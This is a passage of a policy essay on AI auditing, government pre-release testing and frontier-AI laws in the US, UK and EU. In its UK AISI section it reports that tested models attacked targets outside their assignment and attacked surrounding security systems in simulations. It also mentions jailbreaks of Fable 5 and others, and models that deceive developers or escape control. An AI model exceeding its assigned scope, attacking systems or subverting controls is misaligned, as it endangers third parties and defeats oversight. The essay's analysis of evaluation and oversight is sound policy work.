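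AB 1405 has several useful rules on independence. It bars auditors from assessing their own work and from taking on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not staff an audit with anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

The rule for auditors who move to the company is weaker. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. Earlier versions of the bill also banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not, so they can start discussing a job as soon as their work on the audit ends.

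The auditor must report the scope, results and evidence, whether the company followed its internal safety standards and, where appropriate, suggested remedies for faults. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This should make it harder to present a limited test, such as three weeks of queries, as a full examination. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years, so an investigator could examine the work long after the model is no longer in use.

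Auditors must have suitably skilled staff, but they can register without passing an examination or having their past work inspected, so registration does not prove competence. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's own standards, which are well established but were not written for finding jailbreaks. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against licensed accountants.

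SB 813 is meant to test competence by requiring California's Government Operations Agency to consider each applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it would assess. The agency must also set procedures for withdrawing the credential on grounds that include misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) must report every year on their methods and relevant changes in their funding.

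The ban on result-based fees stops a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still give next year's contract to a more lenient auditor. Neither law requires random assignment, pooled funding or routine inspection of completed audits. An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The final law gives the agency the narrower task of setting rules for auditors, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge of the systems is useful, but their employers would benefit from weak rules.

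### What an audit is worth in court

Under SB 813, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The provision uses the word "performed" rather than "passed" and does not specify which side the audit helps. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

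Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. If an audit had found the safeguards strong, the developer could cite it as evidence of care, but the hospital could reply that the auditor spent only a week on the work or tested a different version. If the audit had found the weakness and the developer launched anyway, the hospital could use the report to show that the developer knew about it.

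This gives companies reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a clean report may help them in court and a harsh one may help the person suing them. The pressure would be much stronger if a clean audit gave complete protection, so California was right to leave the decision to the court. Lawyers can also use the 10-year record to expose careless work. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and many jurors may struggle to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

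Under a better rule, courts would give weight to an audit only if the company had not chosen the auditor, or if an independent body had inspected the auditor's work. They would also consider what the company did about any faults the auditor found. Otherwise, a company that hired a strict auditor and repaired nine of ten serious faults could look worse than one whose auditor had found none.

### A faster timetable and evaluators on site

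Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. According to Mondaq, the agency must publish the IVO rules by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in the law. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027, but either is more than a year early. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

The order also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to place IVOs inside the offices of frontier developers. Other subjects included IVO checks of developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. The order did not impose any of these measures on developers.

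The leading developers had already promised to host evaluators on site. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for much longer than METR's Hugging Face investigators did, and someone there every week could notice a change to the filters or a manager overruling the safety team.

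Evaluators who work beside a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, or avoid conflicts with people they see every day. Rotating evaluators and having someone other than the company pay them would help. A developer could call an evaluator "embedded" while providing only a desk and selected documents, so the value of the pledges depends on whether evaluators can enter meetings and read records without asking each time, and whether they can publish a warning that the company dislikes.

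### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

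The one-page accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The committee receives the auditor's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. This resembles the arrangement for company accounts after Enron, except that the accord does not give the committee the choice of auditor, so managers can still make it. The accord also does not promise the public a summary.

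The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies' audit results may therefore not be comparable. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. In the same article, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questions relying so heavily on self-policing.

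Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By then, they are also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date.

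These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company has either hired an auditor by 31 December or not. But a company may hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, and none of the dates is for a first audit report. The January review may therefore have to rely mainly on what the company says about itself.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Six companies looking for external auditors in the same month will strain a small profession. Brundage and colleagues list how to expand auditing quickly without losing quality among the field's most urgent problems. They recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, and suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary skills work together.

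A capable audit team needs people who can attack a model, examine its weights, assess a data centre's security and recognise when managers are hiding something. Large accounting firms have experience with detecting concealment and with independence rules, but would probably have to recruit for much of the other work. Small research groups such as METR know the models well, but METR needed AI agents to get through the Hugging Face transcripts. There are probably enough qualified people for limited audits of a few developers, but not for continuous, company-wide audits of all of them.

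The shortage also weakens the remedies for conflicts of interest. If only four organisations can audit a frontier developer and two have recently worked for it, random assignment can choose only between the other two. Strict cooling-off rules reduce the choice further, and a regulator may hesitate to suspend a careless auditor if nobody can replace it. Pooled funding could help with both the shortage and conflicts of interest if it offered auditors several years of steady work, because they could then hire and train people before the next developer needed them.

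## Government testing before release

Governments can do some of the testing that there are too few private auditors to do, and they can test for dangers that most auditors are not allowed to know about. In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is AISI. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model, so both depend on developers' cooperation.

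### What a state tester adds

An intelligence agency may know about software flaws that nobody has made public, and can check whether a model finds them by itself. A model that finds one almost certainly did not copy the answer from its training data. OpenAI could not be as sure of this when it tested GPT-6 Astra on known flaws, which the model's training data might have described.

Security clearances also help with testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A tester needs to know the right answers to judge whether a model's instructions for a biological weapon would work, and a list of those answers is itself dangerous. Officials can share the list with cleared staff but not with an ordinary audit firm.

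A government tester has no commercial tie to the developer, though it recruits from the same small group of specialists as developers do. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. A government tester also answers to politicians, who may have their own reasons to help or hurt a company.

### CAISI's agreements

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major American frontier labs, but the list omits Meta.

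Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. The developer gets feedback, and the government learns what the model can do. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The total does not show how thorough the tests were or whether any changed a release.

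CAISI has little power to get others to act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to it. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By contrast, the US road-safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so buyers can compare them and manufacturers have a reason to improve them.

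The center is also short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an AP report in La Nación. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the center's entire budget would pay for roughly 17 to 33 audits, with nothing left for research. The White House removed one director in April after four days, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now also runs CAISI.

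In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. By then the administration had renamed the center CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that the center's staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. Some observers told AP that this could bring the center more influence and money. Critics feared that officials might soften or hide findings to please the industry. Both could happen, and outsiders would have trouble noticing softened or hidden findings without published assessments.

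### What UK AISI has found

AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's according to AP, and almost six times according to Transformer, which also reports that AISI has more than three times the staff. Like CAISI, it has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helps organisations defend their networks. Transformer notes that the developers' published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer or reported them privately.

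One of AISI's exercises is a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Unlike separate puzzles, it tests reliability across a whole attack, because one failure can end the attempt. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete all 32 in only about 3% of attempts (0.9³²). At 95% per step the figure is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds. Testers should report how far the model got as well as whether it finished, or the improvement will seem sudden. Even a complete run shows only that the model can take over that simulated network, since a real company may have staff who would notice the intruder early.

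AISI has also tested what models do without being asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) covers results that AISI published on 28 September. AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and every target simulated. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment by going through a supplier they relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

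This is the opposite of the order in OpenAI's own simulation, where GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because the two organisations used different scenarios and AISI counted completed attacks, so a more skilful model could score higher even if it was no more inclined to attack. But someone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was the better behaved model. A second tester with its own scenarios is therefore valuable even when the first is honest. The classifiers were off in AISI's tests, so its figures do not measure how often customers would see such an attack.

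### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to build a system for checking new models, in consultation with several other offices. The section does not name CAISI, though its parent institute is among those consulted.

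The system starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing a pathogen would not be covered.

A developer can then choose to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
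- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks by insiders
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early and can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

The government has access for up to 30 days before the model goes to these other partners. Public release may come later still, which would give selected defenders a head start.

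The order gives testers access and evidence but no formal power over the release. It does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, set a passing score, or require a published report. It also does not specify what should happen if the testers find something alarming on day 29.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists ways the order's review could fail. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order provides no new money. It would also gather sensitive details about the most capable models in federal computer systems, which would make those systems a target for spies.

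The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although the order rules out a mandatory system, its government benchmark for showing when a model has become dangerous is what such a system would need. That reading is fair if the benchmark works, but nobody outside the government and the firms it briefs can currently judge whether it does.

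### The export order against Anthropic

The government had other ways to stop a release. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it.

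Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Reuters saw the letter and reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Lutnick cited the danger of military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia using the models. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert said the department had never used this power before. Export specialists also doubted that the law applied, because customers use these models over the internet and the export rules do not control remote access.

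Anthropic believed the real trigger was a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities. The company said the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, it warned that applying such a standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its warning is plausible. AISI had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the previous December, so few models could stay on sale if one jailbreak were enough to withdraw them.

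According to a person close to Anthropic, the government helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. If so, the model passed a government check and went offline three days later. The approval apparently followed no published standard, so outsiders can't tell whether new evidence overturned it or different officials disagreed. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and to have had little influence on the decision.

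On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His second letter did not lift the requirement for Fable 5.

### Whether the framework is a licence in practice

On the same day, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get it at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

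The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the same government carried a threat. The argument also has support on the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had predicted that the voluntary programme would be involuntary in practice concluded in June that the prediction had come true.

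Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop it from trying. This argument is good on what the order can require, but weaker on what companies will do. A developer that sued might win only after its model was out of date and after angering a government that can also cancel contracts. It may prefer to wait two weeks, so the government can pressure companies without any rule that a judge could strike down.

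The evidence for a licensing system comes mainly from two cases in June, before the framework existed. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use, or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. Until the document is public, outsiders cannot check whether developers are free to refuse.

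The government has good reasons to keep part of the testing system secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and the questions might also reveal which flaws American agencies know about and which kinds of attack worry them most. Publishing an exact threshold could help a developer tune a model to score just below it.

Without helping an enemy, the administration could keep the contents of its tests secret but publish who decides, how long a review takes, what a developer may do if it disagrees, and how the administration chooses trusted partners. The choice of partners is especially sensitive because early access is valuable. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives a powerful new model to one political party's national committee before an election, but not to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but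 the public could not find out if the list of partners were secret.

### Whether American agencies go first

The administration has also tried to control which governments see a model. In September, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the National Cyber Director's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

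An American official said the aim of the request was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners. That is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws, since each extra copy or account must be protected. But the request put the best-funded government tester in line behind one that had lost two directors in a year. Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying that only some US organisations could have it. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to other leading models, including GPT-6 Astra.

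The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had soon dropped the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented. Even if the request was dropped, the episode showed that AISI's access depends on Washington's consent as well as the developers'.

### The bills before Congress

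Several members of Congress want to put government testing into law. None of their proposals had passed by December 2026.

| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force, but creates a voluntary framework | Bill introduced on 10 November 2026 and referred to two House committees | Discussion draft issued on 4 June 2026; still a draft in July |
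| Who tests | The NSA sets the threshold; several agencies take part | The NSA | CAISI, with regular audits of the largest developers |
| Must developers submit a model before release? | No | Yes, if it is covered | The published summaries describe no such duty |
| Time for review | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days | None stated |
| Effect of a bad result | None stated | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations first | No power to block a release described |

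The American AI Security Act would have the Commerce Department write the detailed rules. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA the model itself, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. They would have to do so again after any substantial modification. Otherwise, a developer could submit a more limited version and upgrade it later. The review would also cover whether a model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which the executive order leaves out.

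The rule that a developer may release a model if the government misses its deadline protects companies from officials who would delay a decision to avoid having to defend it. But an understaffed agency would let models be released unchecked, and a government that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving the agency's posts empty.

According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft Act would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. CAISI would evaluate systems and write voluntary standards, and large developers would have to report serious safety incidents. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft requires twice-yearly audits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic,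 and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. That freeze helps explain why the draft met opposition from House Democrats within hours, although one of its two leaders was a Democrat.

The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power for the president to restrict a dangerous model if Congress required him to disclose any use of that power, and if courts could review its use and Congress could override it. It cites two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with these problems.

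All of these bills are short of time, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any that have not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They would then be four Senate votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, but he thinks supporters of an AI bill could probably win those votes. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he considers very hard at the current level of concern. Trump has opposed binding safety rules, although his new Super Intelligence Force, formed in October after companies signed the White House Accord, soon announced that developers must report security incidents.

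### Required review against voluntary access

A required review would delay releases in an industry where time matters. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days, and a 60-day review would have taken up most of that period. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors, whose models may never undergo an American review. But if hospitals and power companies can use a model to repair their systems before criminals get it, part of the delay protects people even when the testers find nothing.

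The shortage of testers may be a bigger problem than the delay. OpenAI released three Astra-generation models between September and November. If five developers kept up that pace and every release needed a review, the NSA would receive about 15 models in three months. It would have an average of five reviews running at once if each took 30 days, or ten if each took 60. Every review would need people who can attack a model and hold a security clearance.

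Extra money would not solve everything, because the testing methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, told AP that there is no standard process for checking how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who looks only at the final booking could miss a serious mistake along the way. It would make sense for the NSA to concentrate on claims that require secret knowledge to check, such as whether a model can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software, and leave the rest to private auditors.

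The risk of political misuse is the most serious objection to giving the government more power. Before it imposed the export controls, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The controls may have been justified anyway, as even the Center for American Progress accepts. But neither a company in Anthropic's position nor its customers can tell whether the government is punishing the company for its model or its politics.

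This objection applies at least as strongly to the present arrangement, which Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy", made up of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. A statute could limit officials by requiring them to apply published criteria, give reasons, meet a deadline and defend their decision in court. The bill does set a deadline. Under the informal system, a developer has to guess what officials want, and the public learns about the decision from a leaked letter or a chief executive's post.

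Required reviews may also favour the largest companies, which already have lawyers, cleared staff and contacts in Washington. A 60-day wait would be much harder for a start-up with one product to survive than for Google. Setting the threshold by capability rather than company size would spare most small developers, because few of them build models near the frontier. The informal system also favours incumbents, because companies that officials know well can negotiate and help choose the partners that get early access.

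When access is voluntary, the most reckless developer has the most reason to refuse it. A careful company may welcome free testing by people with secret knowledge, but one that suspects its model would fail can keep the model from them. A narrow law covering only the most capable models would close that gap, and it could bind the government as well as the developers. The law would need to come with enough money for the testers, because under the House bill a model can be released even if nobody has time to finish reviewing it.

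## What laws require before release

Congress has not passed a law on releasing AI models, but three American states, the EU and China have binding rules. The weakest require a developer to publish its safety policy, and the strictest require it to satisfy a regulator before launch. One way to compare them is to ask whether anyone outside the company would discover a lie about a model's security before customers got the model. For example, a developer might announce that its model withstood 40 hours of expert effort when its red team had got past the safeguards in six hours, with an attack that would help someone shut down a power grid.

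### Publish a policy: California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using their own models internally.

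The law sets no standard for any of these practices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or similar crime, or a model that escapes control.

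A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved by the time it releases a new model. A system card published on launch day, like GPT-6 Astra's, is enough if it contains this information.

The lie about version 4 would be illegal under SB 53, which bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't assign anyone to test the model or check the summary before launch. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. An employee on the red team could report the lie to the Attorney General, and the law would protect them from retaliation. It would not protect hired testers, because legislators removed contractors from the bill.

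If the lie did come out, only the Attorney General could sue, for at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the developer might argue that it had considered the six-hour attack unrealistic.

The incident rules have gaps too. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in probably did not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, since no deaths were reported and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. It might have counted under a provision on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but that provision excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

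A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The public might therefore not learn that a rule was weakened until after the developer has released a model that the old rule would have blocked.

### What California left out

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have gone much further. Before training a model that cost over $100 million in computing, developers would have had to protect it against sophisticated attackers and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the bill would have required them to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable.

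From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The Attorney General could have read the full audit report and asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train.

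Even SB 1047 did not require an official to approve a release. It would have required a senior executive to sign a statement of compliance, but the executive could have done so up to 30 days after launch. The requirement might still have discouraged the lie about version 4, because a named person would have had to vouch for the claim.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. SB 53 still relies on a computing threshold, but it drops the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. An early version required annual audits from 2030, a date the Assembly committee said was chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those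 that cause actual harm.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the lighter approach, arguing that legislating too early may entrench bad rules while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later by relying on companies to design and disclose their own practices and on public bodies to verify their claims. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

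SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification, although the case for gathering evidence first is reasonable. Companies supply most of the evidence, and the law gives the state no testing programme of its own. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Even Carnegie's writers want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For now, the law's main benefit is that it puts a company's promises in writing, so a prosecutor can later compare them with the company's records.

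New York has a similar law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas a Californian framework describes how the company "approaches" it, so a vague framework would be easier to challenge in New York. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states allow only 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger.

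New York has given more people the chance to notice a false claim. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes a new office that will administer the law within the state's financial regulator, and an AI enforcement unit that the Attorney General announced in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that the testing centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

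Large developers must also register. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information. Registration gives the state a contact, but it doesn't show that a model is secure. The lie about version 4 could still go unnoticed until after launch, because a developer with a good framework can still report a false test result.

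### Test and document: the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers to test their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can know about a model well before its release.

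Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

These duties cover misuse and the protection of weights more directly than the American laws do. The article does not define "adequate", but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the act.

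A signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It also writes a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, much as a safety case does. It should send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can submit an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

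The code also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. This exception is hard to avoid while so few people can do the work, but it lets companies release models with less evidence.

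The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, which makes the lie about version 4 a serious financial risk. But the Commission does not have to evaluate a model before release, so it might read the false claim on launch day and investigate months later.

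Article 15 of the same act separately covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires protection against attempts to manipulate training data or the model itself, so it addresses poisoning more explicitly than Article 55 does. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the act's requirements. For most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, providers do this check themselves. Outside bodies assess products that already need outside certification and some biometric systems.

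The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a high-risk system advertised as "compliant with the AI Act" may not have passed a conformity assessment.

In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and advanced general-purpose models. They included testing before deployment, records that outsiders could check and conformity assessments. In December 2025, the government decided in its National AI Plan to rely mainly on existing laws instead, so the guardrails remained a proposal.

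### Be audited: Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. The requirements to publish a framework and hire an auditor take effect a year later, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies much of California's law. From 2028, the Illinois act requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they have complied with its section on frameworks and public reports. That section also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit includes checking what the developer has told the public.

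The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's offices without taking notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the developer.

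An auditor who read the red team's records would probably find the six-hour attack on version 4. But Illinois does not tie the audit to a release, so the audit could come nearly a year after launch. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, and an annual audit held on a random date would have only about a one in five chance of falling within a period that short. The auditor could also miss the lie if nobody had recorded the attack, because the law does not expressly require new tests of the model.

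Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report states whether the developer substantially complied and describes any material deviations, the methods used and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The state also receives only a redacted version, even if it asks for the report. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have demanded an unredacted copy.

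The weakest part of the Illinois law lets developers redact information to protect cybersecurity or public safety. A description of a working jailbreak could qualify on both grounds. The Attorney General needs such details to judge whether the company lied, even if there are good reasons to keep them from the public. The maximum fines are the same as New York's and apply to developers. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

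Illinois also requires companies to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. Researchers could then search many reports for missing tests or results that changed without explanation. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in the state. Like New York's registration, the statement covers ownership and contact details rather than security.

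### Obtain clearance: China

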